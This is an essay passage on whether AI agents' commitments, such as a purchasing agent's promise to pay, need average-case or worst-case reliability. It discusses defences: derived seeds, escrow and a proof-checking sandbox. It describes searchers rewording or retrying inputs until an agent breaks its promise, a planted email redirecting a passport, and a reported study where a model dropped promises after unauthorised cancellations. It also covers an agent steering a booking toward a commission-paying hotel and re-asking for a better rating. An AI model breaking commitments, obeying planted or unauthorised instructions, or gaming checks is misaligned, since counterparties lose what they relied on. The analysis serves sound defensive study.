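# When average-case rather than worst-case reliability is enough for commitments made by AI models

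## What it means for a model without memory to commit itself

A commitment is a statement to another party that one will act in a given way later, made so that the party can rely on it. Memory, reputation and the courts help ensure that people and firms keep their commitments. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, now make commitments too. An agent that books rooms, places orders or answers customers tells people what it will do, and they plan around the answer. But the models themselves keep no memory from one run to the next. The run that has to keep a promise has only the information about it that someone has put in its input, and the person who received the promise has to judge how likely that run is to keep it.

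That judgement could use either of two measures. Average-case reliability is the rate at which a model keeps its commitments across the situations that arise in ordinary use. Worst-case reliability is the rate in the least favourable situation that anyone could bring about. Some people think only the worst case matters, because somebody who gains from a broken promise will look for that situation. Others think average-case reliability is enough, at least when nobody is looking for the worst case, when looking for it is expensive or easy to notice, or when something outside the model punishes or repairs a breach.

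Suppose a workshop uses a model as its purchasing agent. The agent orders machine parts from a supplier for 100 and promises payment on delivery. Making and shipping the parts costs the supplier 90, so the supplier gains 10 if it is paid and loses 90 if it is not. A week later the parts arrive. The workshop's software starts a new run of the same model and gives it some documents, and this run decides whether to release the payment. The workshop is the deployer, the firm that runs the model and on whose behalf the model makes commitments. The supplier is the counterparty, to whom the agent made the commitment. The second run's context is everything it has available when it decides.

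Researchers on multi-agent systems describe a commitment as a list of parts. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, use six: a debtor, a creditor, the action owed, the condition that makes it due, the time window for doing it, and a release that ends the obligation. They call a promise empty if the agent has no means of carrying it out. The purchasing agent can pay, so its promise is not empty. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, hold that only the creditor, or someone authorised by the creditor or the operator's policy, can give the release. The agent can therefore keep the money if the supplier waives payment, but it still owes payment if a colleague at the workshop without that authority tells it not to bother.

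### What the later run sees

Language models are stateless, meaning they keep no record of one exchange to use in the next. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, point out that a model will not recall an earlier commitment unless somebody puts it back into the input. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, describes an interface that is stateless by default, so the caller sends the full conversation with each request. Callers can write the earlier replies themselves, so these need not come from Claude. A trial feature lets the server store the conversation instead, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request, which is too soon for a commitment that depends on parts arriving in a week.

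The workshop's software may show the second run the whole negotiation, a summary of it, or only the invoice. It may leave out a promise the agent made, or insert one the agent never made. Deployers can give an agent a database or a file of notes, and many do. Those notes become part of the context, and whoever keeps them decides what they contain. Perrier and Bennett conclude that any apparent persistence comes from how a user selects and summarises earlier outputs, not from the model.

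Even a fixed context does not determine what the model will do. A language model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, but the output can still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes an experiment in which the company sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size depends on traffic, and batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. When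 the company used routines whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical, although a speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26.

This kind of noise is therefore an engineering problem with a known and fairly easy solution, but solving it would not make the purchasing agent reliable. A fully deterministic agent either always pays or never pays in a given context, so it fails every time in any context where it does not pay.

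Sensitivity to wording looks harder to remove. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and also tested five paraphrases of each instruction. Agents that solved a task once often failed it on another attempt. Many also did worse when only the phrasing changed, though they coped well with technical faults such as tool timeouts. The study did not test promises, so its results apply to commitments only by analogy.

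In a simulated office chat built by Wei and colleagues, an assistant makes a promise in the same words every time, and only the later messages differ. With no instructions about who may cancel, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs after a colleague with no right to release it told it directly not to go ahead. Across direct cancellations, hints and automated notices, it dropped promises without checking in 28% of runs. Adding one paragraph of instructions on who may cancel reduced this to 1%. The promise and the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) were the same throughout, so the differences came from text supplied from outside the model.

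### Committing through a policy

Game theorists call the second run's position imperfect recall, which means that a player no longer has information it had earlier in the game. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the best-known example. A driver in a bar is planning his way home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, the second leads home, worth 4, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The driver knows that when he reaches an exit, he won't be able to tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one.

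The driver cannot follow the plan "straight on at the first, exit at the second", because it requires different actions at two intersections he cannot tell apart. Points that a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and a strategy assigns one action, or one set of probabilities, to the whole set. If the driver exits with probability x at each intersection, his expected payoff is 4x(1 − x) + (1 − x)². Never exiting gives 1, and tossing a coin gives 1.25. The best rule is to exit with probability 1/3, which gives 4/3.

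The example is a paradox because the driver seems to have a reason to drop his plan once he is on the road. Suppose he cannot randomise and has planned never to exit. At an intersection he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems to be worth 2, more than the motel. Piccione and Rubinstein traced the conflict to an ambiguity about whether an information set is a point where the player decides or one where he executes an earlier decision. They had no firm view on how to resolve it, though they called commitment to the original plan the normative rule. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations on the road differ from those in the bar, but that no inconsistency follows. Wei Dai, in a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, favoured the simplest course, recomputing the best plan at each intersection and carrying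 it out.

The purchasing agent has a similar reason to break its promise. When the second run starts, the workshop already has the parts, and a model that reasons afresh about what would serve the workshop best may conclude that it should keep the money. To be paid, the supplier needs a model that keeps the promise at that point without reconsidering it.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, apply the idea to AI. If many users deploy the same agent in many contexts, one can treat all the copies as a single player with imperfect recall, since no copy has the information another had. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older reading that fits just as well, in which the player is an organisation whose members act at different times on shared instructions. In a language model, the weights take the place of the instructions.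 They fix the model's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each context.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) defines a strategy as having bounded memory if any two histories with the same visible recent part lead to the same action probabilities. For a stateless model, the visible part is the context. Suppose two histories end with the same invoice and delivery receipt, but the agent agreed to pay on delivery in one and only after an inspection in the other. If the workshop's software passes on only the invoice and the receipt, the two contexts are identical, so the model must be equally likely to pay immediately in both cases, whatever it agreed to earlier.

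The first run can influence the second only by leaving a written record, which helps if the deployer passes it on and the policy gives it weight. The two runs also cannot settle on a joint plan by tossing a coin in advance. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) notes that, for forgetful players in general, such coordination would itself be a form of memory. A stateless model can therefore commit only through its policy, and its promise is worth something to the supplier to the extent that the policy that produced it also pays in the contexts where payment is due.

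### The two standards in symbols

Write k(c) for the keep rate in context c, meaning the probability that the model honours the commitment when c is what it sees. Let D be the distribution of contexts in ordinary use, so that D(c) is the share of occasions on which c turns up. Let C be the set of all contexts that somebody could bring about. The average-case standard uses

A = E[k(c)] with c drawn from D, that is, the sum of D(c) × k(c) over all contexts,

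and the worst-case standard uses

W = the minimum of k(c) over all c in C.

The minimum exists because contexts are strings of limited length, so there are finitely many, though far too many to check one by one. W depends heavily on which contexts C includes. If the workshop's software accepts only signed invoices in a fixed format, most of the strange documents that might confuse the agent never reach it, and W may rise without any change to the model.

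The figures in the following table are invented, but they show how far apart A and W can lie.

| What the second run sees | Share of ordinary use | Keep rate | Contribution to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The promise, the invoice and the delivery receipt | 90% | 0.998 | 0.89820 |
| The same papers in unusual wording | 9% | 0.98 | 0.08820 |
| The invoice and receipt without the promise | 0.9% | 0.40 | 0.00360 |
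| All the papers, plus a colleague's mistaken note that the supplier has waived payment | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00001 |

The contributions add up to an average of 99.0%, while the minimum is 1%. The mistaken note affects the average so little that if developers trained the model never to be misled by it, A would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point. Rabanser and colleagues kept their safety scores out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason: an average would make an agent look good if it behaved safely 99% of the time and did catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Their tests covered natural variation and accidental faults but not deliberate attacks, so they estimate something like A and don't measure W.

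W is also the lowest average that any distribution over C could produce. The average becomes W if someone finds the mistaken note, sees that it works, and attaches a copy to every order.

### When it pays to rely

Whether 99% is good enough depends on the stakes. Let G be what the counterparty gains if the model keeps the promise and L what it loses if the model breaks it, and let k be the probability of keeping. Relying on the promise is worth kG − (1 − k)L on expectation, and declining to deal is worth nothing. Relying is the better choice when kG exceeds (1 − k)L, which rearranges to

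k > L / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the reliance threshold. For the supplier, with G = 10 and L = 90, it is 90/100, or 90%. An agent that pays 99% of the time is well above this threshold, and the supplier gains an average of 9 per order.

Now suppose that the supplier has borrowed against this payment and would lose its factory without it, a loss of 10 million. With the gain still at 10, the threshold becomes 10,000,000/10,000,010, or about 99.9999%, so the supplier can tolerate roughly one breach in a million. With the same agent at 99%, the expected loss on each order is nearly 100,000. When L is much larger than G, the tolerable breach rate is close to G/L, which can be far lower than the rates people ordinarily find reassuring.

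The formula assumes that the stakes are the same in every context, which is often false. Suppose the agent pays for all small orders, 1% of orders are a hundred times larger, and the agent fails on exactly those. The keep rate is 99%, above the threshold, which is still 90% for every order. But for every 100 orders, the supplier gains 10 on each of the 99 small ones and loses 9,000 on the large one, an average loss of about 80 per order. A counterparty who relies on an average should therefore weight each promise by the money at stake.

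Where the stakes are uniform, the two standards often lead to the same decision. If W is above the threshold, the supplier can rely on the agent in any context. If A is below it, the supplier should not rely on the agent even when everyone involved is honest. The standards differ when A is above the threshold and W is below it, as with the agent in the table, where A is 99%, W is 1% and the threshold is 90%. Suppose that someone hostile picks the context in a fraction q of orders and always picks the worst one. The keep rate is then (1 − q)A + qW. For this agent, it stays above 90%, and the supplier can still rely on the agent, as long as q is below about 9%.

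### Who might look for a breach

A searcher is anyone who tries contexts to find one in which the model breaks its commitment. Searchers differ in what they gain and in how much of the context they control.

In the simple version of the example, the supplier is unlikely to look for wording that makes the agent miss a payment, since it wants its money. But if the contract carries a heavy penalty for late payment, or a missed payment would free the supplier to sell its next batch to a better customer, the supplier profits from a lapse. It also has a way to cause one, because it writes the invoice that the second run will read. The incentive is even clearer when the commitment is a refusal. If the agent has declared that it will never pay more than 100, every supplier has a reason to look for wording that gets it to pay 110.

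An outsider may also profit. A rival supplier might want the relationship to fail, and a thief might want the payment to go to another account. Outsiders control less of the context than the supplier does and have to get their text in through an email or a web page that the agent reads. On the other hand they can practise. Where the model is on public sale, anyone can open an account and try wordings on it for as long as they like, and a wording that works there has a good chance of working on the purchasing agent, which runs on the same weights. (Access of this kind also lets an honest counterparty test an agent in simulation before trusting it, a possibility that Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, analyse.)

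The deployer, here the workshop, is in the strongest position to break the commitment. It saves 100 if the agent does not pay, and it writes the instructions, chooses the documents and can rewrite the history. Even in an ordinary context where the agent pays with probability 0.99, the workshop can run it 100 times, with a 63% chance of getting at least one refusal, and act on that refusal. It can also ignore the agent's decision and not pay. Against a dishonest deployer, a high worst-case keep rate therefore protects the supplier only if the model's decision triggers the payment and the deployer cannot override it.

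The choice between average-case and worst-case reliability therefore depends largely on the model's surroundings: whether anyone who would gain from a lapse can add text to the model's context, how much it would cost them to find a wording that causes one, and how much a breach would harm the party who relied on the promise. The cost of searching is easy to misjudge from a single order. Spending 500 to find a wording that saves 100 per order loses money on one order, but the model's policy stays the same until the developer retrains or replaces it, so the wording can be reused, and by the sixth order the savings exceed the cost of the search.

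## The case for judging a commitment by its worst context

A searcher decides what to show the purchasing agent after the developer has trained the agent's model, fixed its weights and put it on sale, so the searcher can choose a context to suit the finished model. If the agent pays in 999,999 kinds of context and fails to pay in one, a searcher who finds that one will use it, and the agent's behavior in the others won't help the supplier get its money. Against such a searcher, the commitment is only as reliable as W, the lowest keep rate in any context the searcher can bring about, regardless of the average.

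On the strict view, a counterparty should therefore rely on a commitment only if W is above the reliance threshold. The keep rate doesn't have to be perfect. A model that samples its words gives almost every token some tiny probability, so its keep rate is never exactly 1, but the supplier in the example needs only 90%.

Supporters of the strict view would still judge a commitment by its worst context, even though real searchers have limits and may never find it. They argue that failed attempts leave a searcher no worse off, that an average gives almost no information about the contexts a searcher will use, and that the most valuable promises attract the most determined searchers.

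### Trying again

A clerk who has refused the same odd request ten times will be suspicious of the eleventh and may warn colleagues. A stateless model has no record of earlier attempts unless the deployer's software logs them and adds them to the context. Without that record, someone searching for a context in which the model breaks its commitment can fail any number of times and start again from the same position.

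Let p be the probability that the model breaks the commitment on one try, so that p = 1 − k(c). It keeps the commitment on one try with probability 1 − p, and on n independent tries in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one breach is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the model keeps its commitment 99.9% of the time (p = 0.001) and the searcher makes 3,000 tries (n = 3,000), the chance that the model keeps it every time is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The searcher therefore has about a 95% chance of getting a breach. That chance reaches 50% after 693 tries and 99% after about 4,600. To limit a searcher with 3,000 tries to a 10% chance of success, the developer would have to reduce p to about one in 28,500.

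The formula applies where the searcher can discard the runs in which the model kept its commitment. A supplier that wants 110 from an agent committed to paying at most 100 can do this by asking again after each refusal. A workshop that wants an excuse not to pay can also do it, by rerunning its own agent until it gets one. A thief who needs to divert one particular payment, however, has only one try at it, but can practise elsewhere.

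The tries also have to be independent, with the same p each time. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows how much this matters in a different setting, where language models repeatedly attempt mathematics problems. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as in the formula. Averaged over all the problems, that chance falls much more slowly, following a power law, because the success rate per attempt varies widely between problems and is tiny for some.

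Commitments may well behave similarly. Suppose two agents each break a commitment 0.1% of the time on average. The first has a 0.1% chance of breaking it in every context, while the second always breaks it in one context out of a thousand and never in the rest. Someone who picks a context at random and tries it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting the first agent to lapse at least once, but only a 0.1% chance with the second. If they pick a new context at random for each try, the chance is 95% with either agent. Once they find a context in which the second agent lapses, they can reuse it and the agent will lapse every time.

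### What an average leaves out

The average keep rate A does put some limit on how badly a model can behave in a particular context, and the limit is easy to calculate. The overall breach rate, 1 − A, is the sum of D(c) × (1 − k(c)) over all contexts. No term in the sum is negative, so no single term can exceed the total. This gives

k(c) ≥ 1 − (1 − A)/D(c).

For an agent with A = 99%, a context that makes up 90% of ordinary use must have a keep rate of at least 98.9%. For any context that makes up 1% of use or less, the lower bound is zero or negative, so the average doesn't constrain the keep rate there. The colleague's mistaken note in the earlier table had a share of 0.1%, and a document that a searcher wrote for the purpose has a share of almost zero. Testing the agent on a larger number of ordinary orders would estimate A more precisely, but the average still wouldn't constrain the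 keep rate in such rare contexts.

Models generalise, so an agent that keeps its commitments in familiar contexts will probably keep them in similar contexts that arise by chance. But someone looking for failures picks a context because the model fails in it, and such contexts need not be exotic. In the office chat that Wei and colleagues simulated, a plain instruction from an unauthorised colleague was often enough to make the model fail.

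Higher stakes raise the reliance threshold and give more people a reason to search for a context in which the agent breaks its commitment. This increases q, the fraction of orders in which someone hostile picks the context. If q reaches 50%, the keep rate of the agent in the earlier table falls from 99% to 50%. A good record on small orders is weak evidence about a large one, because q may have been close to zero when the agent earned that record. The relevant stake can also be larger than any single contract. If a thousand workshops use the same model and each owes a supplier 100, a wording that gets the model to break all of these commitments is worth up to 100,000.

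All of this assumes that the searcher can try again cheaply and unobserved. The repetition formula overstates the danger when searching costs money or somebody notices it.

### What cryptographers learned about resets

Cryptographers have faced a similar problem. They had designed protocols for parties that remember what they are doing, then asked what happens if an opponent can wipe that memory and start again. In *Resettable Zero-Knowledge*, Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues (2000) studied this for zero-knowledge proofs, in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

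In one classic protocol, the prover can lose its secret if the verifier is able to reset it. Suppose the prover wants to show that 23 has a square root modulo 77, meaning a number whose square leaves the remainder 23 when divided by 77. It knows that 10 is one, since 100 = 77 + 23, but wants to keep the 10 secret. (Real protocols use numbers hundreds of digits long.) The prover picks a random number, say 6, and sends its square, 36. The verifier then asks for either the random number (6) or its product with the secret (60). Neither answer alone helps the verifier find the secret. But a verifier that can reset the prover and make it reuse the same random number can get both answers, then divide 60 by 6 to find the 10.

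The worry was practical because ordinary smart cards have no power supply of their own, so anyone can reset one by disconnecting it. All the zero-knowledge protocols known at the time failed when the prover was reset. Bellare (2001) took up the same question for identification protocols, where an attacker resets the prover to an earlier state to impersonate it later. In Canetti and colleagues' model, the verifier can also clone the prover and talk to all the clones at once. The clones have no information about one another or about being clones, and runs of a language model are in much the same position.

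The prover can prevent this by deriving its random choices from what the verifier sends. At the start, it picks a secret pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone who does not know the function, and applies it to the verifier's message. The order of the conversation also has to change, because in the square-root protocol the prover chooses its random number before it receives anything. Canetti and colleagues therefore began with a protocol in which the verifier first commits to its questions in a sealed form that it can later open but not alter. If the verifier resets the prover and sends the same sealed questions, it gets the same conversation and learns nothing new. If it sends different ones, the prover's choices are effectively independent of its earlier ones, so the verifier gains no more than it would from several separate conversations. This construction hides which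 of several possible secrets the prover used. A longer one achieves full zero knowledge, assuming that the discrete logarithm, a standard problem in number theory, is hard to compute.

Goyal and Maji, in *Stateless Cryptographic Protocols*, connected this work to parties with no memory, which compute each outgoing message by applying one fixed function to the incoming one. They built secure protocols for most efficiently computable tasks in which every party is stateless, so lacking memory does not in general rule out worst-case guarantees. Those guarantees depend on the fixed function, and a language model's function comes from training, without a proof that it meets them.

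A deployer could make identical contexts always produce identical actions by computing the seed for the model's random draws from a secret key and the whole context, and by using the routines that Thinking Machines tested to keep server traffic from reintroducing variation. In a context with a lapse probability of 0.001, the model would then have one chance in a thousand of always lapsing and would otherwise never lapse, so sending the same request 3,000 times would be no more likely to produce a lapse than sending it once. If a workshop reran an agent that keeps its commitment 99% of the time, hoping for a refusal, its chance of getting one in 100 runs would fall from 63% to 1%, as long as somebody else held the key.

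Rewording the requests defeats this. If 3,000 requests differ by a comma or an invoice number, they have 3,000 different seeds, and at the same lapse probability the chance of at least one breach is back at 95%. A fresh conversation does no harm in the cryptographic protocol because each conversation is safe by itself, but each fresh draw from a language model carries its own risk of a breach. A new wording can also raise that risk, whatever the seed. The deployer can limit rewording by reducing every invoice to a few fixed fields before the model sees it, so that many wordings become one context, though this approach suits negotiations less well.

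### Letting an action run only with a proof

If training cannot guarantee the model's behaviour in every context, another option is to enforce the commitment from outside the model. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose that an agent must prove that an action respects the contract before the action can run. The agent works inside a sandbox called the Airlock and can affect the world only through tools that the Airlock controls. With every tool call, it must submit a mathematical proof in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The Airlock determines what the agent has to prove, checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Otherwise, the agent gets an error message.

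The statement to prove covers everything the agent cannot see. Write OK(s) if the state s satisfies the contract, and R(s, s′) if the call could lead from s to s′ at any moment while it runs. For every state s that fits what the agent can see and satisfies OK(s), the agent must prove that

- R(s, s′) holds for at least one s′, and
- OK(s′) holds for every s′ with R(s, s′).

The second condition would hold trivially for any call that the tool's description does not cover, so the first condition stops the agent from exploiting such calls. The full version also allows for changes between when the agent looks and when the call runs.

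The guarantee follows by induction. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the guarantee, and every permitted operation keeps it in such a state, so the contract never violates the guarantee. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's aims or what text it has read, so the theorem holds for every agent and every sequence of requests.

The paper's running example is a travel contract. A family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa, and the Airlock holds a 300-euro fee in escrow. The agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the call fails because the hotel has no rating and so no proof exists. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock records each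 verdict and returns it for the same question. Like a derived seed, this stops the agent from repeating a request to get a better result. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, and that call also fails, so the Airlock blocks both actions without having to detect the bribe or the attack.

For a promise of restraint, such as never paying more than 100, this meets the strict standard. The keep rate is 1 in every context, including those in which the model tries to pay 110. A promise to do something is harder, because a gate can block a wrong action but cannot make the agent take the right one. The contract handles this with escrow and a deadline. The workshop would deposit the 100 before the supplier ships. The supplier's agent would then prove that the delivery service has recorded the parts, and the Airlock would release the money without asking the workshop.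 If the deadline passed first, the workshop would get its deposit back. The second run of the purchasing agent would no longer decide anything, so the workshop could not profit from rerunning it or rewriting its notes.

The theorem rests on seven assumptions: the proof checker accepts only valid proofs; the tool descriptions cover everything the tools can do; the Airlock's own routine starts the contract properly and keeps it between calls; the software runs as specified; the records match the world; the clauses capture the protection the parties want; and the agent has no other way to act. Someone has to establish these assumptions, but none is about the model's character, so the parties can establish them once and then change models freely. Ciliberto and colleagues provide machine-checked proofs of the framework, but leave open how often agents would find the proofs they need in time and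 what a contract would cost to write.

### Models that prove their answers

A second research programme trains the model to produce the proofs. It starts from the example of a student who asks a model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The student knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that doesn't settle whether this answer is right. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024; published at NeurIPS 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*) proposes Self-Proving models, which give an answer and then prove to a verifier, a simple hand-written program, that the answer is correct.

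The definition holds the verifier to a worst-case standard and the model to an average-case one. The verifier must be sound, meaning that for every input, every wrong answer and every prover, however powerful, it accepts with probability at most s, a small number called the soundness error. The model is β-Self-Proving if, on inputs drawn from a given distribution, it produces an answer that the verifier accepts with probability at least β. The model is therefore correct at least β − s of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sorts earlier work by the same distinction, separating guarantees that limit false acceptance for every prover strategy from those that only limit an average error.

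Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is 6, and a proof consists of two whole numbers, such as 3 and −2, for which 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 30 and 42 and that the equation holds. Any common divisor of 30 and 42 must also divide 3 × 30 − 2 × 42, so none can be larger than 6. No false answer can pass this check, so the soundness error is exactly zero.

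The team trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training method | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning from the verifier's decisions | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples of accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

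The best self-proving model was right slightly less often than the ordinary one, and it failed to prove 4% of its answers. But the user knows which answers to trust. Both shortfalls may be larger on harder tasks, and with these methods each new kind of question needs a separately trained model.

When this design is applied to commitments, the model's average-case reliability determines how often business goes smoothly, and the verifier's worst-case reliability determines whether a breach can get through. A missing proof only delays the action if the promise was one of restraint, but it leaves the supplier without its money if the promise was to pay. For promises to pay, it is therefore better to have the supplier provide the proof, as the escrow arrangement does.

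The repetition formula also applies to verifiers. With a soundness error of 0.001, a cheat with 3,000 tries would again succeed 95% of the time. But the designer of a verifier can make the error as small as they want. In the square-root protocol, a prover that does not know the secret passes one round with probability 1/2 and 40 rounds with a probability of about one in a trillion, so 3,000 attempts give it about three chances in a billion. There is no equally dependable way to reduce a language model's error. Running the purchasing agent 40 times and taking a majority vote would reduce random lapses, but in a context where the agent pays only 1% of the time, the vote would make non-payment almost certain.

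### Promises without a formal specification

Both programmes need a precise statement of what counts as keeping the promise, and many promises lack one. An agent may promise, for example, to treat a customer fairly, to use its best efforts, or to find a hotel that suits a family. Even a contract that looks precise can omit an essential requirement. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates to match, so an agent could fulfil every clause and still book a useless trip.

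Defenders of the strict view reply that much of what people need to rely on, such as amounts, recipients, deadlines and limits on disclosure, is already formal. For the rest, the parties can appoint an expert when they sign, for example a particular model with a particular prompt, and agree to treat its recorded verdict as the truth. That makes the outcome predictable, but the searcher can then look for the expert's worst context instead of the agent's, perhaps by writing a hotel description that gets a bad hotel a good rating. *Trust but Verify* (2026) makes a related point about interactive proofs. When the verifier is a language model near the limit of its competence, it may reject good arguments or miss flawed ones, so the formal guarantees don't automatically hold.

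Defenders of the strict view can still reply that a vague promise does not become more dependable because nobody can check it, and that a counterparty relying on one should keep its stakes low. This reply is consistent, but it concedes that for a large class of everyday promises, the strict view offers no way to construct a dependable commitment and can only recommend caution.

### Whether people meet the standard

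Another objection is that no person or firm has ever met the worst-case standard. Some story would deceive almost any clerk, and some bribe or threat would sway almost any manager. Suppliers still ship goods on credit every day, so trade can't require worst-case reliability.

Defenders answer that a model, unlike a clerk, can be copied. A searcher can try a different story on each of a thousand copies in private, then use the best one on the original, which has no record of the attempts. A wording that works on a model may also work wherever that model runs, whereas a trick that fools one clerk may fail on the next. People also have something to lose when they break their word. Ciliberto and colleagues note that the law does not generally treat an AI agent as a person who must answer for a breach, and that legal duties alone would not give it a reason to care, although the people and companies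 behind it may remain liable.

People also apply something like the worst-case standard to each other when the stakes are high. Banks require two signatures for large transfers, and house buyers pay through escrow, even though most bank employees and sellers are honest. These rules limit what one person can do on a bad day or under pressure, much as the Airlock limits what a model can do in a bad context.

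These replies justify holding models to a stricter standard than people when someone can practise on the model, or when a single success would be lucrative. They are much weaker for a small order between a workshop and a supplier that both want the deal to go through. Nobody there is copying the model or testing stories on it, and requiring worst-case reliability would hold the agent to a higher standard than anyone applies to a clerk.

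## The case for average reliability when nobody is looking for a breach

When both sides want to complete a small order, the average keep rate A is the natural measure of reliability. The contexts come from ordinary business, such as an invoice in the usual layout, a delivery receipt, or occasionally a missing page or a confusing note. Bad contexts can arise by accident, but A already includes them, weighted by how often they occur.

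The worst-case rate W may describe a context that never arises. The agent in the earlier table pays 99% of the time on average but only 1% of the time in its worst context. A supplier applying the strict standard would refuse to deal with this agent, giving up an expected gain of 9 per order to guard against someone seeking out that context when nobody is. Average reliability can be enough even if not everyone is honest, because this agent stays above the reliance threshold with a few hostile orders.

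### Ten thousand promises

A supplier that receives many small promises has another reason to look at the average. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 promises to pay and keeps each with probability 98%. The supplier again gains 10 from a kept promise and loses 90 from a broken one, so its average gain is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 90 = 8 per promise, or 80,000 in total.

The likely spread of the total around 80,000 depends on whether the breaches are independent, meaning that one breach makes the others neither more nor less likely. The supplier is 100 better off when a promise is kept than when it is broken, so the standard deviation for a single promise is 100 × √(0.98 × 0.02) = 14. If the promises are independent, the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of their number, so for 10,000 promises it is 14 × √10,000 = 1,400. The total will then fall between 77,000 and 83,000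 about 95% of the time. The supplier would lose money overall only if the agent broke more than 1,000 promises, which is 57 standard deviations above the expected 200. The supplier can therefore treat breaches as a running cost of 2 per order, like breakages in transit.

Now suppose that all copies of the agent fail together. With probability 98% they keep all 10,000 promises, and with probability 2% they break them all. The expected total is 0.98 × 100,000 − 0.02 × 900,000, which is 80,000 again. But the supplier now has a 2% chance of losing 900,000, as much as it gains in nine good rounds.

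Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If every pair of breaches has correlation r, then n promises carry as much risk, relative to their size, as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. For the 10,000 promises, this gives:

| Correlation between breaches | Expected total | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80,000 | 1,400 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 80,000 | 14,000 | 99 |
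| 1 | 80,000 | 140,000 | 1 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice in a few hundred orders, yet it makes the standard deviation ten times larger. At that correlation, even a million promises spread the risk no better than 100 independent ones.

A small supplier with a single order has a 2% chance of losing 90 with or without the correlation. The correlation matters to anyone who holds many promises at once, such as a large supplier, a bank that lends to suppliers, or an insurer. In The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says that the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims from one AI provider's error. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* covers a report Kalinich co-wrote, which includes a scenario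 (not a forecast) in which a severe AI event causes about $100 billion in direct losses.

### Why copies fail together

All copies of a model share one policy, but once training has fixed that policy, the result of each run depends only on its own context and random draw. If two orders have unrelated contexts, the chance that the agent breaks both promises is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, the same as for two unrelated agents with the same keep rate. Breaches become correlated when the contexts have something in common. For example, an update to a popular accounting program might add the line "hold for review" to every invoice, and every copy that reads the line as an instruction would stop paying on the same day. Breaches can also spread between agents that read one another's messages, since one agent may copy a breach that it sees go unpunished.

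When copies of a model face the same task, their failures can be strongly correlated. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) gave two copies of a Mistral model the same 6,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy, and used ordinary code to check whether each copy had broken a rule of its contract. One copy failed on 39% of the tasks and the other on 37%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about 15% of tasks, but both failed on 36%, which is 90% of the tasks where at least one copy failed.

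The first copy passed its work to the second, so it may have passed on some mistakes too. But when copies worked separately in another arrangement, the overlap was still about 83%. Replacing the second copy with a Google model reduced the overlap only modestly, from 90% to 79%, presumably because some tasks are hard for any model.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. The errors of agents running the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, so ten of them had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. When the agents ran different models, the correlation was about 0.40, and ten of them were equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

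The 10,000 purchasing agents handle different orders, with different suppliers and papers, so on most days their breaches are probably much closer to independent than these figures suggest. The figures would be alarming if every agent handled the same order. The average is a good guide to a large portfolio of promises only if the causes of failure arise separately in each order. A supplier can partly check this by asking what the orders have in common, such as the software, the invoice template or the instructions from head office.

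### Low-stakes alignment

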